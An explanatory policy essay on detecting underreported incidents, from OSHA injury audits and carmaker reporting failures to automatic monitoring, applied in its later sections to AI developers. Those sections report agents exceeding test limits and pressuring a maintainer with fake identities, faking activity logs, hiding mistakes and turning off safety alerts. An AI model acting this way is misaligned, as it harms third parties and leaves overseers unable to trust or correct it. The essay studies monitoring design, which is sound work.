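Auditors cannot find an event that left no record by checking company records alone. If a worker bandages her own hand and tells nobody, the injury will appear in neither her medical file nor the log. Absence records help identify injuries that kept people at home, and interviews help identify the rest. Outside records such as compensation claims can also reveal injuries missing from the company's files.

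A company may also alter its records before the auditor sees them. OSHA gives employers only four business hours to produce their injury records, which leaves little time for rewriting, but a company that expects a visit has longer. In the audits of 2003 records, the log the auditor saw had a different case total from the employer's earlier submission at 66 of the 251 sites, higher at 39 and lower at 27. Some differences came from clerical and similar errors in the submission, but the most common explanation was that the employer had since updated the log with new information, as employers are supposed to do. An auditor cannot easily distinguish an honest correction from one made because the company expected a visit. Dated copies of the log would help, as would records the company does not control, such as those of an outside clinic.

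Fear can keep workers from telling inspectors about unrecorded injuries. Two thirds of the health practitioners in GAO's survey had seen workers who were afraid of being disciplined for reporting an injury, and such workers may also be reluctant to talk to an inspector at their workplace. Under the procedure for the emphasis programme, inspectors told workers that their statements would stay confidential as far as the law allowed, but that OSHA might have to disclose their names in enforcement or court proceedings. A worker who hears this may reasonably decide to say nothing. Inspectors could also talk to former employees, who have less to fear from the employer.

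An audit two years after an injury can still measure underreporting, but it cannot lead to a citation for leaving the injury off the log, because OSHA has only six months to issue one. VOSH's *Recordkeeping Policies and Procedures Manual* (2025), from Virginia's workplace safety agency, reproduces the federal directive that took effect in January 2025 and explains the limit. If a worker suffers a recordable injury on 1 April, the employer has until 8 April to log it, and OSHA has until 8 October to issue a citation.

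Oddly, the limit also leaves an employer that destroys an injury record open to citation for longer than one that never wrote it. The first can be cited for more than five years, because the law requires it to keep the record that long, while the second is safe after about six months.

The 2025 directive, which replaced a 2004 manual, instructs inspectors to collect the logs for the current year and the three before it. Suggested checks include comparing them with any on-site clinic's first-aid log and asking where the nearest emergency room is. The directive also requires inspectors to document policies that could discourage reporting, such as prizes for low injury counts. But in ordinary inspections, inspectors still largely decide for themselves whether to interview workers about injuries missing from the logs, even though GAO had identified interviews as the main gap in the dedicated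 audits.

Finally, there may be too few audits to change how employers behave. With about 250 audits a year among 130,000 worksites, a given site could expect one every 520 years. Even if every audit caught every omission, a company that cared only about money would report only if the penalty were at least about 520 times the cost of reporting. Inspectors also check injury records during ordinary safety inspections, which raises the chance of discovery, but OSHA carried out only about 39,000 of these in 2007 among 8.6 million private worksites.

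A good estimate of underreporting takes about the same number of audits in a large industry as in a small one, but deterrence takes more audits as the industry grows. The 251 audits of records from 2003 were enough to estimate the share of accurate worksites to within about three percentage points, and the estimate would have been almost as precise if there had been ten times as many worksites. A regulator with a small budget can therefore measure underreporting even if it can't pay for enough audits to deter it. It will get more from the same budget if it audits soon after the events, interviews workers every time, and chooses some companies at random and others because they look suspicious.

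## Spotting companies that report implausibly few incidents

One way to choose which companies to audit first is to look for those that file far fewer reports than others doing a similar amount of similar work. A regulator can estimate how many reports each company should have filed, then calculate how likely an honest company would be to fall that far short by chance. This requires no access to company files, so it is easy to do for a whole industry. But it shows only that a count is unusually low, which may be because the company had few incidents.

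### Calculating how many reports to expect

The analyst first chooses a measure of exposure, such as hours worked for injuries or vehicles on the road for car defects. Revenue is easier to find but often has little to do with risk.

The analyst then adjusts for the mix of work. Suppose a logistics company's staff worked 400,000 hours in warehouses and 1 million in offices last year. Employers across the industry report 12.5 injuries per million warehouse hours and one per million office hours, so the analyst would expect 0.4 × 12.5 + 1 × 1 = 6 reports from the company. If half of the industry's hours are in warehouses, its overall rate is 6.75 per million hours. An analyst who applied that rate to all 1.4 million hours would expect about 9.5 reports and exaggerate any shortfall.

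Suppose that the company filed only one report. If incidents happen independently and every company has the same underlying rate for each kind of work, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution. With E reports expected, the chance of exactly n is

P(n) = e^(−E) × Eⁿ / n!

For E = 6, the chance of no reports is 0.25% and the chance of one is 1.49%, so the chance of one or fewer is about 1.7%. An analyst who investigates anything with a chance below 2.5% would flag this company.

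A smaller company, expected to file 1.5 reports, has a 22% chance of filing none even if it reports every incident. At the same 2.5% cutoff, an analyst would flag a company that files nothing only if they expected at least 3.7 reports from it.

The method's main weakness is that the expected number usually comes from other companies' reports. If every company files half the reports it should, the expected numbers will also be too low by half, and no company will stand out. A benchmark can identify companies that report less than their peers, but it can't be used to estimate how many reports are missing across the industry unless the expected number comes from an outside source such as insurance claims.

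### Allowing for real differences between companies

Even among companies doing the same work, some have better training or newer machines. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the underlying rate vary from company to company. A number called the shape, k, controls how much the rates vary, with smaller values meaning more variation. The variance of the count is E + E²/k, so for E = 6 and k = 2 it is 24, compared with 6 under the Poisson model. The chances of filing no reports or one report are

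P(0) = (k / (k + E))ᵏ = (2/8)² = 6.25%

P(1) = P(0) × k × E / (k + E) = 6.25% × 2 × 6/8 = 9.4%

Together they come to about 16%, so the analyst would no longer flag the company. The filing is the same in both models, but whether the analyst flags the company depends on how much honest companies differ.

An analyst can estimate k from a group of companies with the same expected count E, using k = E² / (s² − E), where s² is the variance of the counts they filed. But some of that variance may come from underreporting. The analyst would then be counting concealment as ordinary variation, which makes the worst companies harder to spot. The analyst can avoid this by estimating k from records that companies do not control.

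More data does not fully solve the problem. With k = 2, a company expected to file 60 reports still has a 5.5% chance of filing ten or fewer. The chance of filing a sixth or less of the expected number never drops below about 4.5%, however large the company, because that share of honest companies have true rates that low. Comparing companies within narrower groups, such as refrigerated warehouses of a similar age, helps more because the true rates of similar companies differ less.

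### Small companies and false alarms

Small companies tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a league table of raw rates, because one incident changes their rate so much. A funnel plot accounts for this by plotting each company's ratio of filed to expected reports against its expected number of reports, E. Curved lines mark the range that chance would usually produce, which narrows as E grows. Under the Poisson model, the lower line is at roughly 1 − 1.96/√E. A company expected to file four reports falls below it only by filing none, while one expected to file 100 does so by filing 80 or fewer.

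If the regulator needs a ranking, it can shrink each company's ratio towards the industry average of 1. The usual formula is (filed + k) / (expected + k), which moves small companies the most. The table applies the formula with k = 2 to three companies.

| Expected | Filed | Filed / expected | After shrinkage | Chance of so few, Poisson | Chance of so few, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 22% | 33% |
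| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | Below 0.001% | 5.5% |

The smallest company has the worst raw ratio, but the largest looks worst after shrinkage and is the best one to audit.

Testing many companies for low report counts produces false alarms and still misses some underreporters. Suppose 200 companies should each file about six reports a year, but 20 of them file only a third of what they should. If the regulator investigates every company that files one report or none, it will investigate about three of the 180 honest companies, which filed that few by chance. Each underreporting company files two reports on average and has a 41% chance of filing one or none, so the regulator will catch about eight of the 20.

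A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but catch even fewer underreporters. The Bonferroni correction divides a 5% cutoff by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. Even a company that filed nothing would pass, because an honest company has a 0.25% chance of filing nothing, which is above the cutoff. Combining several years of reports works much better. Over three years, an honest company should file 18 reports and an underreporting one about six. If the regulator investigates every company that files nine or fewer, it will catch about 18 of the 20 underreporters and wrongly flag only about three honest companies. These figures assume that the honest companies have the same underlying rate, so real results would be worse.

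### Inspecting workplaces with low injury rates

OSHA inspects some workplaces because their injury rates are low. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes its main programme of planned inspections outside construction. OSHA uses the injury summaries that employers submit each year to list workplaces with high or rising rates. It also picks a random sample of workplaces with low rates, which a US Department of Labor notice describes as "markedly below industry averages", to check that their data is reliable. It picks another random sample from workplaces that failed to submit a summary. Otherwise, an employer could avoid inspection by sending nothing.

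A low rate is more surprising in a dangerous industry, because the expected number of injuries is higher. OSHA's earlier plans reflected this. In 2005 and again in 2008, OSHA increased the number of low-rate workplaces it selected from high-rate industries.

Small workplaces often report no injuries simply by chance. OSHA's inspection programme covers workplaces with 20 or more employees and uses rates for injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. If an industry averages three such injuries per 100 workers a year, a workplace with 20 workers should average 0.6 a year, and about 55% of honest workplaces of that size will have none in a given year. A workplace with 200 workers should average six. OSHA selects low-rate workplaces using a single year of data, so unless it favours large ones, many of the resulting inspections will be of small employers that had an ordinary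 year.

OSHA reports that the programme led to 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, with more violations per inspection than its other planned inspections outside construction. That result combines all the lists, so it is not evidence that low rates point to missing injuries. The 2009 recordkeeping campaign is more relevant because it initially targeted low-rate workplaces in dangerous industries, and inspectors found violations at more than half of the workplaces they inspected.

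English NHS bodies also treat a low rate of incident reports as a possible sign that staff are not reporting. The mix of reports can help distinguish underreporting from safe care. Suppose similar hospitals file 50 reports per 1,000 days of patient care, one of which describes severe harm. If a hospital files ten over the same number of days and one is severe, its staff are probably leaving out minor incidents. If it files ten and almost none are severe, it may be safer, or its staff may be failing to report incidents of every kind. Comparing the mix does not require a measure of exposure, but it cannot detect a hospital that leaves out the same share of minor and severe incidents.

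### Missing reports at Honda and Fiat Chrysler

US vehicle regulation makes it possible to compare benchmarks with known numbers of missing reports. Congress passed the TREAD Act after a wave of tyre failures, mostly on Ford Explorers. The cause became clear only after more than 200 deaths, according to The Detroit Bureau. The law requires carmakers to send early warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Larger carmakers must report every quarter on claims and notices that blame a vehicle defect for a death or injury. They must also report production figures, which give NHTSA a basis for estimating exposure.

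In 2015 the advisory firm Stout Risius Ross compared 11 carmakers by dividing the number of death and injury reports each had filed over ten years by the estimated number of its vehicles still on American roads (Claims Journal, 2015). Volkswagen had reported 34 incidents per million vehicles, one-ninth of the average rate, according to Gardner Web's *New VW Issue*. Honda and Fiat Chrysler, which had both admitted to underreporting, had filed at least twice as many reports per vehicle as Volkswagen.

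NBC News' *Questions Raised on VW's Reporting of U.S. Deaths, Injuries* cites an NHTSA study of crash records from 2010 to 2013 that found Volkswagen's fatality rate was about average, so safer cars do not easily explain the gap. But the study did not cover injuries, and because a fatal crash leads to a report only if someone blames the vehicle, Volkswagen's customers may have made fewer claims. Volkswagen said it took its reporting responsibilities very seriously and would continue to evaluate the findings.

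A gap this large could also arise without underreporting. If honest carmakers' rates varied as much as in the k = 2 model, a given carmaker would have about a 2% chance of reporting a ninth of the average or less, and there would be about a 21% chance that at least one of 11 would do so. With less variation, both chances would be much smaller. The comparison was a good reason to audit Volkswagen, but not enough to accuse it of breaking the law.

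Honda's case shows how a benchmark can mislead when companies define incidents differently. The law requires carmakers to report written claims but not oral ones. In a statement that Torque News reproduces, Honda said that some other carmakers reported oral claims too, which explained "the vast majority" of the difference between their totals and its own. If so, their reports were a poor guide to how many Honda should have filed. But Honda had also failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. It had reported 1,114 over the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so its reporting fraction was about 39%.

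That fraction depends on how one reads the rule. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014), which Honda commissioned from an outside lawyer, found 431 missing reports under Honda's own interpretation, which would make the reporting fraction 72%. The reviewers found the other 1,298 only when they also counted documents, such as police reports, that Honda's investigators had obtained themselves. Honda later accepted that its interpretation had wrongly excluded certain third-party documents. The reviewers counted doubtful cases as missing reports, so the 39% may be slightly too low.

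A mismatch between two sources, rather than a low rate, seems to have alerted NHTSA to Honda's underreporting. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA staff compared Honda's early warning reports with a spreadsheet that Honda had supplied for an airbag recall. They could not find about half a dozen of the spreadsheet's deaths and injuries in the reports. Two of these involved vehicles too old to require a report, but the rest led to the discovery of the wider problem.

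Klein traced many of the missing reports to Honda's software. The program that collected claims for NHTSA skipped any file with no date entered for a written claim. Legal staff often opened a file after a phone call and left that date blank when a letter arrived later, because nobody had told them it mattered. The program also skipped files with certain complaint codes, so a clerk who chose the general heading "brakes" instead of a more specific fault would unknowingly exclude the claim.

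Klein argued that Honda had not deliberately concealed the reports, partly because the same blank boxes appeared in files on products such as pressure washers, which Honda did not have to report. The missing reports also covered many models, roughly in proportion to sales. Honda was paying for the review, but these patterns fit a software fault better than an attempt to hide one dangerous defect. Looking for a sudden fall in reports would not have worked, because the faults dated from the start of the scheme.

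The gap persisted after people noticed it. According to a Honda question-and-answer sheet, an employee had recognised part of the problem in 2011, but apparently nobody followed up. After NHTSA's call, Honda changed how staff entered claims and pulled just over 100 old files, but it did not get back to the two NHTSA employees. NHTSA opened a formal investigation only in October 2014 (NHTSA, *Honda EWR Reporting*, 2016). Honda paid $70 million the following January. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, half was for the missing death and injury reports, or about $20,000 each, and half was for leaving out warranty claims and other data. Honda also had to pay for two outside audits.

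It is less clear how Fiat Chrysler's missing reports came to light. In a statement reproduced in Autoblog's *FCA US under-reported death and injury claims to NHTSA* (2015), NHTSA said it had told the company in late July 2015 of an "apparent discrepancy" in its data, and that the company found the missing reports while investigating. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) says the company identified the problems itself while reviewing its reporting after a July 2015 settlement with NHTSA. Neither account says that an unusually low rate prompted the search.

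The causes resembled Honda's. According to NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015), Fiat Chrysler's software did not detect when reportable information arrived or changed, and the company had not updated it to include new brands. The failures dated back to 2003, and the company agreed to pay another $70 million. A benchmark might have revealed either company's problem years earlier, but only if NHTSA had first found out which carmakers were including oral claims.

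Regulators can notice some missing reports without statistics. Ferrari paid $3.5 million in 2014 for sending no early warning reports for three years, according to Autoblog. A carmaker that small might honestly have few deaths or injuries to report, so it would be hard to flag using a benchmark. If companies must file a return even when nothing has happened, a regulator can notice when one stops filing.

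### Applying benchmarks to AI developers

Benchmarks are much harder to apply to frontier AI developers, partly because there are so few of them. Five companies are too few to estimate how much incident counts vary among honest developers, and one company with many incidents can dominate the average. An analyst should at least leave out the company she is testing when calculating the expected number. A large developer could also compare its own research teams, which would provide more groups with similar rules and monitoring.

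There is no agreed measure of exposure either, and the choice can reverse which company appears to report fewer incidents. Suppose developer A runs 1 million agents for ten minutes each, developer B runs 100,000 for ten hours each, and both report ten incidents. B has reported ten times as many incidents per run, but A has reported six times as many per hour, because A's agents worked for about 167,000 hours and B's for 1 million. Hours may be the better measure if agents tend to misbehave late in long tasks, while runs may be better if most trouble comes from how people set up the task.

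Differences in monitoring can matter even more. One developer might check every run and catch 80% of incidents. Another might check a fifth of its runs and catch half of the incidents in those, or 10% overall. If both have the same number of incidents and report everything they find, the first will report eight times as many, and a benchmark will flag the second. That flag would still be useful as a sign of weak monitoring.

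*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a monitor at OpenAI that covered 20% of samples and took six weeks to catch agents writing instructions to conceal their mistakes. At Anthropic, a first search of old transcripts missed one of four incidents in which models had reached real systems. The paper studied 18 incidents from 2026 and found no measure of exposure for any of them except those at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

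AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs because the incidents happened during a fixed set of tests. In 122 runs in July 2026, AISI asked agents built on seven models to break into simulated computer networks. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed all the runs, using automated searches and expert readers, and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

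| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8% |

The strength of the evidence for a difference between the two named models depends on whether one counts actions or runs. If both models were equally prone to unsanctioned actions and the actions were independent, there would be a 0.2% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two or fewer of the 19. But three fake accounts created by one agent are not three independent failures. Counting runs instead, the chance that at most one of the ten would involve GPT-5.6 Sol is about 1.7%. This still overstates the evidence, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Mythos 5 probably did behave worse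 in this test, but one cannot tell from the data by how much.

The clean results for the other five models are even weaker evidence. These models had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes, and it is unclear when they understood that their actions were real. The test therefore does not support using the 21% rate to predict 210,000 runs with unsanctioned actions in 1 million office tasks.

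Other tests confirm that models' behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs when Anthropic recreated its own hacking incidents, nearly four times its rate in AISI's test. They also cite a hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour when developers ran models with the software and safeguards used in released products.

The AISI figures could be a benchmark only for tests run under nearly the same conditions. If another laboratory ran Mythos 5 on the same task 43 times with the same access and prompts, we would expect about nine runs with unsanctioned actions. If the laboratory reported none, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the transcripts.

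## Replacing discretionary reports with automatic data capture

Software saves transcripts of AI agents as they work, whether or not anything goes wrong. A regulator can apply the same principle to incident reporting by requiring instruments or software that record events automatically. Recording events then no longer depends on someone choosing to report them, but people still decide where the instruments go, what triggers them and who looks at the results.

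### Choosing what to record and who controls it

Instruments that record continuously capture events that nobody anticipated, but somebody has to search the recordings. Instruments that record only when triggered, for example by an air bag going off, produce far fewer records but miss events that their designers did not think of.

Who holds the record also matters, because a company that holds its own can edit it, lose it or never look at it. Storage that accepts new entries but no changes prevents editing, and immediately sending the regulator a copy prevents loss, but neither ensures that anyone reads the record.

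The table compares three regimes that rely at least partly on automatic capture.

| | Australian fishing boats | Automated and driver-assisted vehicles in the US | Chinese power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates a record | Cameras and sensors on the fishing gear | The car's own data, or anyone who tells the company about a crash | An hourly measurement in the chimney |
| Who holds it first | The boat, on a hard drive | The company | The plant, which uploads it to a public website |
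| Who reads it | Analysts on shore, who check a sample | The company, which then reports to the regulator | Local environmental officials and the public |
| How the operator could interfere | Blocking a camera or losing a drive | Not searching its data | Omitting or falsifying readings |
| What people still judge | Which species an animal is | How much the damage will cost | Which boilers to monitor |

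### Cameras on fishing boats

Australian fishing crews must keep a logbook of the fish they keep, the fish they throw back and any contact with protected species. In July 2015 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) introduced cameras in several fisheries, including a tuna fishery off the east coast and a gillnet fishery for shark off the south coast. Analysts aim to check 10% of each boat's hauls against its logbook, and AFMA gives the crew feedback.

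*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from the first two years with cameras to those from the six years before. It included only boats that fished in every year, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the gillnet fishery. The table lists some of the entries that rose significantly, shown per 1,000 hooks for tuna boats and per 1,000 metres of net for gillnet boats.

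| Logbook entry | Before cameras | With cameras | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna boats: target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 | 2 times |
| Tuna boats: unwanted species thrown back | 3.11 | 6.88 | 2.2 times |
| Tuna boats: turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | 6 times |
| Tuna boats: seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | 9 times |
| Gillnet boats: dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 11 times |
| Gillnet boats: seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 12 times |

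Reports of fish that crews kept did not rise significantly. We would expect this if the cameras changed reporting rather than fishing, because AFMA already had an independent check on those fish when boats landed them.

The increases give a rough estimate of the fraction crews reported before the cameras. If tuna boats caught seabirds equally often in both periods and the later logbooks were complete, crews had previously reported one in nine of the seabirds they caught. The later logbooks were probably still incomplete, which would make the earlier fraction lower.

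The weak point is the assumption that real encounters did not increase. Emery and colleagues cannot rule out an increase, and they had no similar boats without cameras for comparison. But seabirds, turtles and dolphins breed too slowly to become several times more common in two years, and the boats had not noticeably changed where they fished. Reports of protected sharks did not rise in either fishery, so either the cameras did not improve every kind of report or crews were already reporting sharks fairly well.

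AFMA's reporting priorities also seem to have mattered. It had told gillnet crews that dolphins and sea lions were the priority, and six months after the cameras arrived it said it would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish. Reports of dolphins and seals rose sharply, but gillnet crews' reports of discarded non-target species did not increase.

A pilot in Palau suggests that cameras alone may not be enough. Boats with and without cameras reported similar catches and discards, but nobody was auditing the logbooks or giving crews feedback. This is only weak evidence that the checking changed the Australian logbooks, because the Palauan and Australian fisheries differ in other ways.

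Checking 10% of hauls can deter omissions because the more hauls a crew misreports, the more likely an analyst is to check one of them. The chance is 10% if the crew leaves out one event and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if it leaves out events from ten hauls, provided that it cannot predict which hauls the analysts will choose. Emery and colleagues recommend setting a standard for logbook accuracy and penalising crews that fall short. A similar programme in British Columbia already penalises crews for poor reporting of discards. Possible penalties include a review of all their footage or an observer on board at their own expense.

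The cameras have not made the logbooks fully reliable. *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data* (Emery, Noriega and Parsa, 2023) found that the gillnet boats' logbooks agreed well with the footage for most fish that crews kept, but less well for discards. Agreement also varied widely between boats, so AFMA could use the comparison to decide whose footage to check more often.

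### Crash reports that depend on a car's data

In the United States, automatic capture feeds a duty to report, but the company stands between the data and the regulator. In 2021 NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash is reportable if the system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, in the 30 seconds before impact, and one of these conditions applies:

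- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company has five days to report.
- A vehicle in the crash needed towing, but only if an automated driving system was involved. The company again has five days.
- An automated driving system was involved in a less serious crash that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Some cheaper crashes count too, such as those involving no other vehicle. The report is due by the 15th of the following month.

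The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Under the order, notice includes vehicle data, a news story or a customer's phone call, even if the company has not verified the information. A company therefore cannot delay a report by saying it is still investigating.

The 2025 amendment made reporting easier. The original order had required companies to upload crash data within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment drops some reports and does not meaningfully address underreporting.

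Two of the changes make missing reports harder to find. Companies used to file every month even if they had nothing new to report, so NHTSA could notice when one stopped. They now file only after a reportable crash. Also, when a carmaker and a software supplier both know of a crash, usually only one of them has to report it. This saves work, but NHTSA can no longer compare the two companies' reports to find crashes that one of them left out.

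Companies also differ in how much their cars record and transmit. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles travel, so analysts cannot calculate crash rates from these data. The duty to report begins only when a company learns of a crash, so the order, like others of this kind, gives companies little reason to improve weak instruments.

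### Tesla's late reports

Even a company with extensive data from its cars can report crashes late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), which opened an inquiry into Tesla that August, lists 123 reports that the company filed several months or more after the crashes. Most concerned crashes that Tesla had to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

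In September NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla had said that it learned of some of the reported crashes from an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it already had the information but had not looked at it. But NHTSA also had preliminary information that communication modules in some cars had malfunctioned, and it asked about outages in Tesla's databases.

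These explanations differ legally. If a car's data reached Tesla and its software failed to pick out the crash, Tesla arguably had notice, since the order counts information received in any form. If a faulty module never sent the data, Tesla had no notice until it heard of the crash some other way. Either failure would produce the same late report, so NHTSA needs the company's internal records to tell them apart. Outsiders may never see them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first answer secret. The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

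Customers' claims provide a check on the car data. NHTSA told Tesla that it had received information in such claims about crashes the company may not have reported at all, and asked for a list. Claims are especially useful for violent crashes, which can destroy the device that transmits the data. The order also covers crashes in which the car was not hit but its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others, and the car may record nothing unusual in these cases.

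A trigger also does not ensure that the company gives a full account. The robotaxi company Cruise reported a 2023 crash to NHTSA but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Checking chimney monitors from space

Chinese power stations must measure their own sulphur dioxide emissions, and a NASA satellite measures the gas independently. From the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to upload hourly readings from automatic monitors to public websites. In July 2014, the limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions.

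Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the two sets of measurements. A satellite cannot separate neighbouring chimneys, so they chose 35 plants with at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. They then estimated how much each measurement fell after the deadline, allowing for season, weather and differences between plants. The table converts their estimates, which they give as logarithms, into ordinary percentages. (The 40% fall appears in the paper as 51%.)

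| | Plants' own monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the 200 limit | 28% fall | 19% fall |
| Regions with the 50 limit | 40% fall | No change |

In the regions with the looser limit, the satellite data probably show a smaller fall because of pollution from other sources nearby. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two falls were almost identical. Other sources do not explain the gap in the strictest regions, since monitors at nearby factories recorded no significant increase that could have hidden a real fall at the power stations.

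The satellite comparison makes the readings in the strictest regions suspect, but it does not show that plants faked them. The sample there is small, probably about seven plants. A 95% confidence interval for the fall in their monitor readings runs from about 4% to 62%, and the satellite data are compatible with a real fall of up to about 17%. Plants could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors, in which case every reading could be accurate and the total still misleading.

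Gaps in the data are another clue, and a regulator could check them without satellite data. Some plants had periods of missing readings, 19 days on average, during which they said their pollution controls were not working properly. In the strictest regions, readings complied with the limit much more often after such a gap than before it, while in other regions compliance hardly changed.

Many plants did not manipulate their data, however. In the strictest regions, the share of hours in which monitors showed compliance fell from 100% to about half when the new limit took effect, so many plants were publishing evidence of their own violations. This is somewhat surprising, because the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. The American order avoids this mistake, at least on paper, by allowing fines of up to $27,874 a day for each late,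 incomplete or untruthful report.

### Thresholds that keep an alarm quiet

An operator can also reduce the number of alerts without touching any data, by making the detector less sensitive. Consider a developer that runs 1 million AI agents in a month, 100 of which break into a system they should not enter. The developer can choose between two settings for its detector:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
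|---|---|---|
| Real break-ins flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 10,000 | 100 |
| Real break-ins missed | 5 | 40 |

Staff have an honest reason to prefer the strict setting, because under the sensitive one fewer than 1% of alerts are real and people soon stop reading them. But if every alert goes to a regulator, the company has a second reason to prefer the strict setting, which is that it produces fewer alerts to report. Someone who sees only the alerts can't tell whether their number fell because agents behaved better or because the company changed the setting.

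Checking random unflagged runs would take too long. At the strict setting, only 40 of almost 1 million unflagged runs are break-ins, so an auditor would have to read about 75,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The roughly 9,900 runs that only the sensitive setting would flag contain 35 of those 40 break-ins, so an auditor sampling from them would need to read only about 850 for the same chance. This works only if the developer keeps the detector's score for every run and tells the auditor which setting it used.

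A sensitive detector is of little use if the people who receive its alerts dismiss them, as FAA reviewers did with automatic flags near Washington. Regulators can measure this by asking when someone opened each alert and what they decided.

### Write-once logs and disabled alerts at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models more safely. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of what agents do in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, and monitoring agents live to catch as many misaligned actions as possible. A serious alert would go to a person on call and automatically pause the run before the run caused harm.

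These measures are sensible, but they would leave the records with the developer. They also cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so they would miss incidents that occur after a company deploys a model internally or to customers. The automatic pause would also interrupt expensive training with every false alarm, which gives staff another reason to choose a less sensitive setting.

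Write-once storage prevents later edits, but it doesn't ensure that the original entry is true. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs. If an agent can write to its own log, write-once storage will preserve any false entries it makes. The entries therefore need to come from software that the agent cannot control.

Agents may also interfere with the monitoring itself. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). OpenAI said the incident had affected nobody outside the company. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

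If they do, alert counts become much less trustworthy, because the runs with the most serious misbehaviour could be the ones that produce no alerts. Write-once storage would not solve this, since it preserves the alerts a monitor sends but does not keep the monitor running. One remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal to a separate system that the agents cannot reach. If the signal stops, the developer should treat the silence as an incident and investigate it, as Chinese officials could have done with the gaps in power stations' readings.

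### Sending alerts straight to a regulator

If software automatically notified a regulator such as Cal OES when certain events occurred, the company could no longer decide whether to report them, and the regulator would learn of them sooner. If the software also sent the number of agent runs, the regulator could calculate a rate, which NHTSA cannot do with its crash data. The triggers would have to be facts that software can check, such as an agent connecting to a network outside its permitted list or someone turning off an alert, rather than judgements about catastrophic risk.

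Privacy is a serious objection to sending whole transcripts, because they may contain customers' messages, code or medical details. Other regimes have faced milder versions of this problem. AFMA's *Electronic monitoring program* includes a privacy impact assessment for its cameras, and NHTSA removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number before publishing a report.

Transcripts could also reveal how a developer trains its models. NHTSA's approach to trade secrets would transfer fairly well. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. It publishes the rest, apart from personal information. An AI notice could similarly contain only the time, the trigger, the number of systems affected and whether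 monitoring was working. However, the written description is often the only part that explains what happened, so the regulator would still need a right to see it in confidence.

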